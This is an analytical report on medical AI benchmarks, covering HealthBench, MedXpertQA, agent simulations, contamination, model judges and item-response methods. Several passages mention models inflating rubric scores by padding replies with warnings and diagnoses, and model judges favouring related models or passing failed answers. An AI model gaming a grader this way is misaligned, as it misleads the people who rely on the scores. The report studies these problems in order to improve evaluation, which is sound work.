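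Experts also disagree about which terms belong in the answer key. In the multiple sclerosis study, the neurologist and the student gave different answers for 165 of the 1,700 decisions. After reviewing these, the neurologist sided with the student on 72. They were working from 17 written definitions, and choosing from thousands of HPO terms leaves far more room for disagreement. Song and colleagues give the example of "lack of sleep features", for which the key has Insomnia. Poor sleep, a separate HPO term, seems just as reasonable.

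The specialists' lists for RARE-PHENIX also varied in length, with a median of 7 terms per patient at the Utah centre and 22 at the University of California, Los Angeles. The centres see different patients, but a threefold difference probably also reflects different habits in listing features. A model that matched the Utah specialists could therefore seem to miss most of the features on a list from Los Angeles.

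A score such as GPT-5.1's 0.81 is hard to judge without a measure of how well experts agree on HPO terms. Shyr and colleagues report an agreement of 0.835, also an F1 score, between experts who marked diseases, signs and symptoms in reference texts about rare diseases. Those experts didn't have to choose codes, and doing so would probably have lowered their agreement. If experts agree about as well on clinic notes, GPT-5.1 may have little room to improve on plainly stated features.

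The test sets for the full task are also too small to rank similar models. Given the margins of error from the 116 case reports, an unpaired test could detect a difference between two systems only if it were about 0.05 or more. GPT-5.1 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.03 on the four synthetic notes. Results can also vary a lot between small sets. In the CHIP competition, the best macro-averaged score for listing patients' features fell from 0.81 on the 20 development articles to 0.65 on the 100 test articles. The baseline, which had no training on the task, fell by about as much, so the test articles were probably just harder.

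The case for the task is therefore strongest for a narrower version, in which the model can search the HPO and has to infer features that the notes don't name. Even on that version, it is unclear how much today's best models could improve. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results for GPT-6 or Gemini 4 on the full task of reading a note and returning HPO terms. The results for GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 cover only mapping phrases that someone had already picked out to HPO terms. The best score on inferred features is 0.53, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Larsen and colleagues have published their notes and answer key, so the test would be easy to repeat on a current model, although models trained since then may have seen the answers.

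## Do the newer clinical benchmarks stay hard, and can their grades be trusted?

Researchers have built three kinds of benchmark to replace the licensing exams: harder multiple-choice questions, free-text answers marked against a list of criteria, and simulated clinical work. On the harder questions, the best reported score rose from about 45% to 78% in 15 months. HealthBench, the best-known free-text benchmark, stopped separating models well within about 18 months. Models still have the most room to improve on simulated work, partly because one mistake can fail a whole task. Many of the newer scores also depend on a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, and these judges agree only moderately well with physicians.

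### Harder exam questions

MedXpertQA keeps the multiple-choice format but uses specialist-level questions. Its text-only part has ten options per question, so guessing scores 10%. When Zuo and colleagues released it in January 2025, the best model, o1, scored about 45% on that part.

Warner and colleagues included MedXpertQA in Medmarks, a suite of 30 benchmarks. A program can mark 19 of them, and the other 11 have open-ended answers. In May 2026, after running 61 models, they described expert-level tests such as MedXpertQA as "largely unsolved" because the average score was only about 24%.

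Single models were already scoring far higher. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on MedXpertQA Expert 2450* listed 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 that same month. In April, Wizwand's *Text evaluation on MedXpertQA Text Only* had listed 78.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The average is low because most of the 61 models are weak. Only five were commercial models that the team accessed online, and many of the others were small. For example, if those five had scored 60% and the other 56 had scored 20%, the average would have been 23%. Adding another small model would lower the average without making the test harder for the best models.

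Average scores can be misleading about headroom. MedQA's average in the same suite is 78.4%, but the leading models have almost no headroom left. On MedXpertQA, the best reported score leaves about 22 points of headroom, not 76.

Warner and colleagues also argue that the questions are too hard for models of every size, since large models averaged about 29% and tiny ones about 15%. But their "large" group includes only models they could run on their own hardware and leaves out the five commercial models, which are the most likely to do well.

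The high scores also warrant some caution, because Wizwand collects results from different teams. Its May page has a second entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro at 58.9%, and the two entries presumably reflect different settings or subsets of the questions. Even the lower score is more than twice the Medmarks average.

Some of the rise may also come from contamination. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, wrote 200 new questions in the style of MedXpertQA's other part, which includes medical images. Every model with both scores did worse on the new questions:

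| Model | Original questions | New questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5% | 64.7% | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8% | 64.1% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 62.7% | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 62.1% | 12.1 |

With 200 questions, each new score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance can't explain the drops. But the new questions may be harder, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are out of date. If specialists answered both sets of questions and did equally well on each, contamination would become the more likely explanation. The new questions also can't reliably rank these four models, whose scores are within 2.6 points of each other.

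### HealthBench: marking answers against a rubric

OpenAI released *HealthBench* in May 2025 to test how models reply to realistic health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for the replies, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful or unhelpful. The score for a reply is

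score = points for all the criteria it meets / total of the positive points.

Suppose a woman writes that her 72-year-old father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has hit his head but feels fine. An invented rubric for the reply could look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to have him examined urgently | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that warfarin makes bleeding more likely | +6 | Not met | Met |
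| Lists warning signs such as vomiting and confusion | +4 | Met | Met |
| Says that he can safely wait at home | −9 | Not met | Met |

Reply A scores 14/20, or 0.70, and Reply B scores (6 + 4 − 9)/20, or 0.05. Reply B contains more medical explanation, but following its advice could kill the father.

OpenAI also published two subsets. As The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* explains, HealthBench Hard has 1,000 especially difficult conversations, while HealthBench Consensus keeps only the most thoroughly validated criteria. Scores on the three versions differ enormously, as the results that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025 show:

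| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

A HealthBench score therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was used. GPT-5 scored 97.0% in Vishwanath and colleagues' comparison of clinical tools, probably because the comparison used the Consensus version. Scores on that version were near the maximum from the start, whereas the best score on the Hard version rose from 32% to 46% within a few months.

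By November 2026 the full version was no longer much use for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks and ranks models on those it keeps, tested eight models on each of eight shortlisted benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to much weaker ones such as Grok 4.3. The team dropped a benchmark if the top three models all scored at least 85 or the standard deviation of the eight scores was 4 points or less.

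Three sets of knowledge questions failed because their scores were too high, while HealthBench failed only because its scores were too close together. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, HealthBench's problem is closer to stagnation than to saturation. The 4-point cut-off is arbitrary, but a test of medical advice should separate models of such different abilities by more than 4 points.

### HealthBench Professional and the problem of testing your own product

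In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. The benchmark has 525 conversations about consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third came from physicians looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

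At launch, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. The underlying model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.1 on its own, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. Physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

OpenAI looked for conversations that were difficult for its own models, which should have put those models at a disadvantage in these comparisons with the physicians and other companies' models. This selection can also exaggerate later progress, because a model sometimes fails an item through bad luck. If developers select items that a model failed, its average on them will tend to rise on the next attempt even if it hasn't improved.

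The physicians' score is harder to interpret. A rubric gives points for each thing a reply mentions, but a doctor answering a colleague normally leaves out what the colleague already knows. The 15-point gap is good evidence that ChatGPT for Clinicians covered more of the listed criteria, but weaker evidence that following its replies would lead to better care.

HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length to reduce the advantage of long replies. Without that adjustment, a model could raise its score by listing every warning and every possible diagnosis, because some of the extra material would match a criterion and most of the rest would lose no points. The adjustment only partly helps the physicians, because a short reply can still lose points for leaving out something obvious.

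OpenAI has other evidence that the physicians' low score isn't just due to the rubrics. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison in which a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies directly. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by physicians for accuracy, completeness and communication, among other things. It also found the model more often recognised warning signs and asked for missing information.

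The same document explains why a developer's own benchmark calls for caution. Physicians review examples of ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics, which its researchers use to improve the product. A model could therefore learn these physicians' idea of a good reply without seeing the test questions. Their idea may be sound, but other companies' models have had less opportunity to learn it.

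OpenAI also controls many of the details when it publishes comparisons. Its table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has these length-adjusted scores:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 to grade them. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a request, OpenAI substituted a reply from Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5.1's score of 58.1 partly reflects Opus 5's replies. If the launch scores came from the same procedure, GPT-5.4 also graded its own replies.

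Outside researchers can repeat the test because OpenAI published the data. *InclusionMed* did so, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the paper's ten leading models in all six medical specialties reported. OpenAI's lead therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI running the test. But *InclusionMed* kept the official rubrics and grader, so its results can't show whether either favours OpenAI's models.

Models rank differently on tests that OpenAI did not write. Claude models take the top three places in the *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis builds from entirely different benchmarks. Claude models also beat GPT-6 Astra on two of the tests of simulated work described below. Those tests require a model to act on records, not just write a reply, so the different order may reflect a real difference in skills rather than a biased rubric.

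Models still have room to improve on HealthBench Professional. In the outside run, the ten leading models had a median score of 69.1 for communicating with patients, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. They most often failed criteria about gathering or clarifying information.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The five benchmarks together have only 32 tasks on patient communication. Scores for safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra, but part of that gap could come from safety filters. The team counted a reply as a failure if the provider's filter kept blocking it, which is most likely with sensitive questions.

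### Simulated clinical work

A HealthBench conversation requires only the next reply, whereas simulated work gives the model a task to carry out. In AgentClinic, for example, the model plays a doctor who must question a patient, played by another model, and order tests before making a diagnosis. This tests whether the model can collect information, although Bean and colleagues found in their trial that simulated patients were much easier to help than real people.

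In the PrIME-LLM study, models were good at naming the final diagnosis but weak at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider before the evidence is complete. The earlier stages of a case therefore need their own test.

MedAgentBench tests whether a model can operate a health record system. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes its virtual system, with 100 patient profiles and 785,000 records. Physicians wrote 300 tasks for it, such as finding a laboratory result or ordering a drug. The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 70% of them.

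A MedAgentBench score of 95.9% for Grok 4.6 has circulated since August 2026. It can't come from a single run of the 300 tasks, because 287 successes would give 95.7% and 288 would give 96.0%. It may be an average of several runs or come from a changed set of tasks. If it is comparable with the launch score, the benchmark has lost most of its headroom. That would not be surprising, since each task is a single request with clear instructions.

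*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PhysAssistBench to test models on doctors' requests, which aren't always clear. The benchmark has 324 sessions of four requests each, based on real hospital records. A session might begin with a request for one blood pressure reading and end with "given all this", so the model has to work out what the doctor means. The model can search the record, question the patient, or enter an order.

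The patient's answers are fixed in advance, so every model receives the same information. This makes the test repeatable, but the test can't show how a patient would react to a confusing question. A physician and trained annotators rated the sessions' realism 4.37 out of 5 on average.

A model judge marks each of the four replies against several criteria, and a reply passes if it meets a set share of them, either 60% or 75%. The session passes only if all four replies do, so small error rates add up, as they did over whole conversations in EHRNote-ChatQA. Even at the 75% threshold, a reply can pass while missing a quarter of its criteria, possibly including the most important one. Du and colleagues conclude that the leading models they tested are still unreliable in this role.

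*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader and more technical test from Microsoft researchers. It has 75 tasks in nine categories, including searching large clinical databases and interpreting very large microscope images of tissue. The model has to explore the raw data and produce a result. A task counts as a success only if the result meets a fixed standard, such as agreement with a reference label, so no model judge is needed.

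The best system solved about 40% of the tasks in the first version, from July 2026. In the October version, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57.3%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each solved 50.7%. Opus 5.5 led by five tasks out of 75, and each model tried each task only once, so the three could be equally good. CT and MRI scans were especially difficult.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) resembles MedAgentBench but has longer tasks. It tests a model on 100 cases from 21 specialties, with 670 checks on its work. Some checks are automatic, such as whether the right order is in the record, and a model judge does the others, such as whether the reasoning is sound. The tested model fails a case if it fails any check in it.

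In the *InclusionMed* run, Claude Fable 5.1 passed the most cases (62%), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (61%) and Gemini 4 Argon (59%). GPT-6 Astra passed 46%. Based on the published failure rates, Fable 5.1 failed about 62 of the 670 checks, so it passed about 91% of the checks but only 62% of the cases.

The ten leading models failed more often at carrying out actions, such as entering the right order, than at finding data. Their median failure rate was 4.9% for finding data, 12.8% for clinical reasoning, 14.6% for documentation and 17.4% for carrying out actions.

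The hardest of these benchmarks, CHI-Bench, tests administrative work. It has 75 cases from US healthcare, including requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. Its simulator contains 20 applications and a handbook of 1,279 documents (*Can AI Agents Automate End-to-End, Long-Horizon, Policy-Rich Healthcare Workflows?*, 2026). The model must follow the handbook's rules, use the right applications and produce the required paperwork.

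The best of 30 systems completed 28.0% of the cases at launch in May 2026. No system completed more than 20% of them in all three attempts, and when systems had to handle every case in one session, the success rate fell to 3.8%. In the *InclusionMed* run six months later, the best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, completed 25.3%.

The small drop doesn't mean that models have become worse, because a score near 25% on only 75 cases has a standard error of about 5 points, and the two teams ran the models with different software. But newer models have shown no visible improvement on CHI-Bench, unlike on the other tests here. Testing experienced administrators under the same rules would show how much of the remaining 75% is attainable.

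### How researchers check a model judge

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge in HealthBench. The judge receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and marks whether the reply meets that criterion. To check the judge, physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 replies, using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Researchers can compare any judge's grades with the physicians'.

The usual measure is macro-F1. It calculates one F1 score for finding the criteria that a reply meets and another for finding those that it doesn't meet, then averages the two. Suppose a judge and a physician each make 100 decisions:

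| | Judge decides "met" | Judge decides "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Physician decides "met" | 60 | 10 |
| Physician decides "not met" | 14 | 16 |

F1 for "met" = (2 × 60) / (2 × 60 + 14 + 10) ≈ 0.83

F1 for "not met" = (2 × 16) / (2 × 16 + 10 + 14) ≈ 0.57

Macro-F1 = (0.83 + 0.57) / 2 = 0.70

A judge that always decided "met" would agree with the physician 70% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.41, so macro-F1 can be used to detect a judge that approves everything.

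OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as a judge, measured against physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries in Google searches, repeated the check on 3,000 of the replies and got a similar 0.707. In the invented example, a similar macro-F1, 0.70, meant the judge and the physician disagreed on 24 of 100 decisions.

Physicians also disagree with each other, and OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with theirs about as well as they agreed among themselves. Bedi, Cui and colleagues found something similar for MedHELM, which used a jury of three models to rate open-ended answers. The jury's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. In both studies, agreement was not very high, either between models and clinicians or among clinicians.

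The HealthBench check also covers only the 34 criteria shared across conversations, which made up 15% of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* used. The rest are each specific to one conversation, and the judge may do better on them, because "mentions that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" is easier to check than a general criterion about whether a reply asks for enough context.

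Random mistakes by a judge matter less than they might seem to, because a benchmark averages thousands of decisions. They do push scores closer together, however. The judge in the example gave credit for 86% of the criteria that were met and for 47% of those that weren't. If a model truly meets a share p of the criteria, and all criteria carry the same positive points, its expected score is

0.86p + 0.47(1 − p) = 0.47 + 0.39p.

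Two models that truly meet 70% and 80% of the criteria would score about 74% and 78%, so the ten-point gap would shrink to four. A perfect model would score only 86%. The real effect on HealthBench must be much smaller, because GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly have scored as low as 16% with so much undeserved credit. Even so, judging errors may be one reason why strong and weak models now have such similar HealthBench scores.

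### Does the choice of judge change the result?

Systematic mistakes are more serious than random ones, because averaging doesn't remove them. For example, a judge may give higher scores to fluent writing or to replies that resemble its own.

Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, tested whether judges could recognise answers that physicians had already failed. They collected 142 such failures from models working on rare diseases, then gave each judge the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. The table shows how many of the failures each judge passed:

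| Judge | Valid grades | Failures passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100.0% |

In one case, a model's reasoning contained clues pointing to a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was a blockage in the first part of the small intestine. The judges gave the answer full marks, while the physicians gave it none. The judges probably credited the reasoning and overlooked the conclusion.

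Medical training did not make HuatuoGPT-o1 a stricter judge. But all four judges are small or old, and GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4 might do much better. The sample also contains only failures, so it shows how often the judges were too lenient but not how often they would have rejected a good answer.

In Medmarks, Warner and colleagues used two judges for nearly all their open-ended benchmarks, GPT-5 mini and a model from either Google or xAI, to reduce the influence of any one model's preferences. For HealthBench they used GPT-5 mini alone because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive, so their HealthBench scores are not strictly comparable with OpenAI's. For a set of diagnostic cases, their human graders preferred the even smaller GPT-5 nano to every other candidate judge, so a larger judge isn't always better.

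The rankings on the two halves of Medmarks differ considerably. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the benchmarks that a program can mark but eighth on the open-ended ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120b rose from eleventh to fourth, and its GPT-5.2 rose from fifth to first. An OpenAI model was among the judges throughout, so this pattern could reflect a bias toward related models.

Another possible explanation is that some models write better answers than their multiple-choice scores suggest. Two medical models from the Chinese company Baichuan, which has no connection to OpenAI, also ranked higher on the open-ended half. A Google model was the second judge on some of the same benchmarks, which should have helped Gemini if judges favour their own family. Marking the same answers again with judges from several other companies would help separate answer quality from favouritism.

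Warner and colleagues noticed that some stronger judge models have enough medical knowledge to overrule a poor reference answer. This can make the grade fairer, but it also makes the score depend on the model's own medical judgment. Replacing the judge with a newer model could change every score on the benchmark, even if the answers and rubrics stay the same.

Researchers have started to build stricter grading schemes. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, pairs GPT-5.1 with a small judge model that physicians helped to train. An answer must meet at least ten of the 30 criteria to earn any credit. This threshold stops a model from collecting points for vague but harmless remarks, but near the cut-off, one wrong decision by the judge can determine whether an answer earns any credit.

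These results support using model judges to compare groups of models whose scores are far apart, particularly when judges from several companies agree, but not to rank two models a point or two apart on HealthBench Professional. Tasks with a definite outcome, such as an order in a record, can be checked automatically, without a model judge.

### How long the headroom lasts

The table compares the best score at launch with the best recent score for the benchmarks that have both:

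| Benchmark | Format | Launch | Best score at launch | Recent best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, text | Multiple choice | January 2025 | About 45% | 78.2% (April 2026) |
| HealthBench | Rubric | May 2025 | 60% | 67.2% (2025) |
| HealthBench Professional | Rubric | April 2026 | 59.0 | 63.4 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| MedAgentBench | Simulated records | 2025 | 70% | 95.9%, if comparable |
| HealthAgentBench | Simulated work | July 2026 | About 40% | 57.3% (October 2026) |
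| CHI-Bench | Simulated administration | May 2026 | 28.0% | 25.3% (November 2026) |

Harder exam questions have delayed saturation by a year or two at most. Models still have some room to improve on MedXpertQA, but the best score has already closed more than half the gap between the launch score and 100%.

Rubrics keep scores well below 100%, but models may not have that much room to improve. Some of the third of HealthBench points that models still miss may be unattainable because physicians disagree about the criteria or the judge misapplies them. HealthBench Professional separates models better for now, but it is eight months old, and GPT-6 Astra beats the clinical product from the benchmark's launch by only 4.4 points.

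MedAgentBench suggests that simulation alone doesn't keep a benchmark hard. The tests with the most room for improvement combine many steps with rules that the model has to look up, and they count the whole task as failed if the model makes one error. CHI-Bench has stayed hard for six months, which is still a short time. HealthAgentBench may not stay hard as long, since its best score rose by about 17 points in four months, although changes between its two versions may account for some of that.

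Fable 5.1 passed 91% of the checks in PhysicianBench, so its all-or-nothing score of 62% mostly reflects occasional mistakes rather than a general inability to do the work. The 62% is more relevant for a hospital that wants a model to act without supervision. If a clinician reviews every step, the 91% may be closer to what they would experience, provided they notice the mistakes.

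## How can a clinical evaluation be built to stay informative?

A test stops being informative when models have seen its answers, when they have mastered its content, or when errors in the answer key hide further progress. No single design prevents all of these. New questions guard against memorised answers, but a model can still master the subject. A trial in a working clinic doesn't depend on a benchmark, but it takes so long that by the time the results appear, newer models have replaced the one it tested.

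### Questions regenerated from a guideline

Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025), in *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, generate new questions from a World Health Organization handbook on childhood illness. They turned the handbook into a graph of linked points: 31 conditions, 79 symptoms, 84 treatments, 15 follow-up schedules and four levels of severity. Each link records one fact, such as which treatment a condition needs. To make a question, a program follows a link, picks an age and one of four wordings, and draws three wrong options that suit the same age group. Because the program can visit every link, the test covers everything in the graph, not just the facts an exam writer chose to ask about.

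On 432 of these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 72% and o4-mini scored 71%. All three scored about 80% on questions that asked them to name a condition from a symptom, but only 52% to 62% on questions about when a child should return for follow-up. There were 29 follow-up questions, so each model's score on them has a margin of error of about 17 points.

The models may have less room to improve than these scores suggest. When the program draws wrong options, it excludes only the keyed answer, so an option counted as wrong can also be correct. One published question asks which condition a 21-month-old with convulsions most likely has. The keyed answer is "Very Severe Disease", but under the guideline convulsions also point to two of the other options if the child has a cough or a fever. The physician who built the graph reviewed all the questions, but no second expert checked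 them and no clinicians took the test. Wording also affected the scores. On one phrasing of the follow-up question, the five models scored between 14% and 57%.

New wording also doesn't help if a model has read the handbook, which is public. Lundin and colleagues therefore suggest testing models on guideline changes made after the models were trained. But once a model has learned the new guideline, it will answer new questions about it correctly. Regenerating the questions makes a high score more believable without keeping the test hard. BRIE did stay about as hard when Cahoon and colleagues regenerated it from admissions two years later, probably because searching hundreds of notes is difficult for any patient.

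The main drawback is the need for expert time. Software couldn't reliably read the handbook's colour-coded flowcharts, so a physician with more than 15 years of experience entered the links by hand. Someone has to do the same for each new guideline.

### Tests that withhold or contradict information

A test can also change what the model knows during a case. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes eight versions of each of 90 cases. One version is unaltered, and the other seven use every combination of three disruptions: leaving out key evidence, inserting a contradiction, and supplying test results late. A contradiction might be a sentence reporting a positive hepatitis marker in a case where the markers are negative. A model judge marks whether the tested model noticed missing information, asked useful questions, spotted contradictions, revised its diagnosis and based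 its conclusion on the evidence. Comparing versions of the same case can show which disruption caused a failure.

Combining missing evidence with late results hurt performance the most. On the cases with images, the share of contradictions detected fell from 100% to 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, 39% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 29% for GPT-5.5. But the team had not inserted any contradictions into those versions, so the low figures must come from contradictions that arose in some other way. There were probably few of them, since only 15 cases had images. When the team used all three disruptions together, the models caught 94% to 100% of contradictions.

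At launch, leading models already had similar scores on two of the benchmark's three sets of ordinary tasks. Nine leading models scored between 92 and 97 on the tasks for agents (models that use tools and act in several steps) and between 66 and 69 on the text tasks. The image tasks separated the models better, with scores from 35 to 52.

The grading is another weakness. On 440 open-ended answers, the automatic scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with human ratings. That check didn't include the scores for the altered cases, so their accuracy there is unknown. Grading is also limited to what a model writes. The protocol for a similar rating tool, *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, states that the tool rates the written reasoning, not the computation behind it.

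### Choosing questions that separate models

Most MedQA questions no longer help to rank the leaders, because all of them answer correctly. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can identify the questions that still help. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. The parameter a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the probability rises as ability increases. When θ equals b, the model has an even chance. The information that a question provides about ability is

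I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P).

An examiner learns the most from a question when the model's probability of success, P, is 0.5, because P × (1 − P) is largest there. If the model is almost certain to succeed or fail, the examiner learns little from its answer.

Suppose two strong models have abilities of 2.0 and 2.4, and every question has a discrimination of 1.5. The last column gives the information at an ability of 2.2, midway between them:

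| Question | Difficulty | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1.0 | 98.9% | 99.4% | 0.018 |
| Well matched | 2.2 | 42.6% | 57.4% | 0.563 |
| Far too hard | 5.4 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.018 |

One well-matched question provides about as much information as 31 easy ones. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it is 0.13 with 100 well-matched questions and 0.74 with 100 easy ones. The gap of 0.4 between the two models is about 2.1 standard errors of the difference with the matched questions, which is just enough to detect, but less than half of one with the easy questions.

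A model has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer to a multiple-choice question with four options. Because of this, the question is most informative when the model gets it right about 68% of the time.

The method can also reveal wrong answer keys. If stronger models miss a question more often than weaker ones, its discrimination is negative, and an expert should check the key.

Estimating a and b requires answers from many models of varied ability, and the estimates may not hold for a new kind of model. Results from human candidates are a poor substitute, since García-Hidalgo found that people and models often struggle with different questions. The formula also assumes that a single ability explains all the answers, which isn't true of a model that reads notes well but calculates badly. A broad clinical test therefore needs a separate scale for each skill.

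### When one developer's failures decide the questions

Choosing questions that a particular model gets wrong makes a test hard with less effort, but it distorts comparisons. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the 200 that A missed become the new test. A scores 0%. If B missed half of those questions too, it scores 50%, even though the two models did equally well on the original 1,000 questions. A new version of A that is no better overall but makes different mistakes could also score 50%, which would look like a large improvement.

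Building a new test from the questions a model fails also concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 original questions are faulty, and the model is marked wrong on 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. The new test will then have 45 faulty questions and 95 sound ones, so almost a third of it will be faulty.

HealthBench Professional is a milder case because it over-represents conversations that were hard for OpenAI's models. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*. Physicians also reviewed the rubrics, which should have removed some of the faults.

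A fairer method is to choose questions using models from several developers and then run every model again for the published scores. If the designers record how much more likely they were to pick a hard question, they can also correct the average score for that selection. A question with 3.5 times the usual chance of selection would count 1/3.5 as much.

### Keeping the questions private

Private datasets such as those in MedHELM protect against contamination because developers can't train a model on questions they don't have. But outsiders also can't repeat the tests or check the answer keys. Physicians were able to find the faults in MedQA because anyone can read the questions. OpenEvidence's perfect score is hard to interpret because the company hasn't identified the 660 questions it used.

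Privacy also depends on how researchers run the test. To test a commercial model, they usually have to send the questions to the company's servers, so they need the company to agree not to keep the questions or train on them.

Splitting one pool of questions at random into a public half and a private half keeps some of the advantages of each. The halves should be equally hard, so a model that does much better on the public half has probably seen some of it. This avoids the main problem with Mercor's new questions, which may have been harder than the originals. With 500 questions in each half and scores near 80%, the gap would need to be about five percentage points to stand out from sampling error. An independent group could test every developer's models on the private half and publish it once a replacement is ready, so others can check the old results.

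### Deciding when to retire a test

Benchmarks rarely come with a rule for retiring them. One possible rule is to retire a benchmark when the standard deviation of its scores falls below a threshold, such as the 4 points that *InclusionMed* used, but the standard deviation depends heavily on which models are included. On the text tasks in *MedBench v5*, the nine leading models have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Adding MedGemma 1.5, which scored much lower, at 43.9, raises it to 7.6 points, even though the leaders are no easier to tell apart.

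A better rule would specify the group of models in advance, such as the best model from each of five developers, and compare their answers question by question. If the leaders are tied near the estimated ceiling, the test should no longer be used to rank them, though it could still serve as a minimum requirement for smaller models. If they are tied well below the ceiling, experts should first recheck the questions that all the leading models miss. Publishing the rule when the test launches would also make it harder for a developer to abandon the test as soon as a rival takes the lead.

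### Scoring the steps as well as the diagnosis

A model that orders every available scan may reach the right diagnosis, but at an unnecessary cost to the patient and the hospital. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective in *PLOS Medicine*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of agents should therefore score the whole course of a case. When a patient has abdominal pain, for example, the history guides the choice of blood tests, and the results guide the choice of scans. A benchmark would check whether each action made sense at that point and whether the model avoided unnecessary tests, unnecessary referrals and dangerous steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking for contraindications.

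More than one sequence of clinical decisions can be acceptable, so one proposal is to have expert panels define a range of sound practice instead of a single correct sequence. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* takes a similar position but adds that an unusual decision must still be safe and fit the evidence.

Two existing benchmarks do parts of this. SCT-Bench tests whether a model can judge how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment, and scores each answer against the distribution of answers from an expert panel. In the usual scoring for this kind of test, if six of ten experts choose "more likely" and three choose "much more likely", the first answer earns full credit and the second earns half. For NOHARM, which measures safety, specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 real consultations, so the benchmark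 can penalise both harmful advice and harmful omissions. Across 31 models, recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and safety scores were only moderately correlated with scores on other benchmarks.

This approach takes a lot of work. NOHARM needed 12,747 expert ratings, about 127 per case, and a simulated hospital has to be built to return sensible results for whatever the model orders.

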